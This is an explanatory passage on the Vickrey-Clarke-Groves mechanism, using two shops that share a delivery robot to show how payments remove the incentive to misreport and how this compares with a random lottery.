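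Payments can remove this incentive. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the coordinator picks the plan with the highest reported total, and each owner pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' returns. Suppose the shops' returns are in euros. If both owners are honest, the robot goes to the nearest address first. The florist gets 6 instead of the 9 it could have had alone, so the bakery pays 3 and keeps 7 − 3 = 4. If the bakery exaggerates tenfold, it gets 10 but pays 9 − 1 = 8 and keeps 2. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that people could have any preferences, and these owners always prefer to pay less.

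The florist also pays 3, and the money has to go to a third party, because returning it to the shops could bring back the incentive to lie. A lottery that picks one shop at random and follows that shop's favourite plan would also keep both honest without payments, but it gives them averages of 5.5 and 5, compared with 7 and 6 from going to the nearest address first. The payments also set the weights by treating a euro as worth the same to both shops, so an owner with more money to spend has more influence over the robot.
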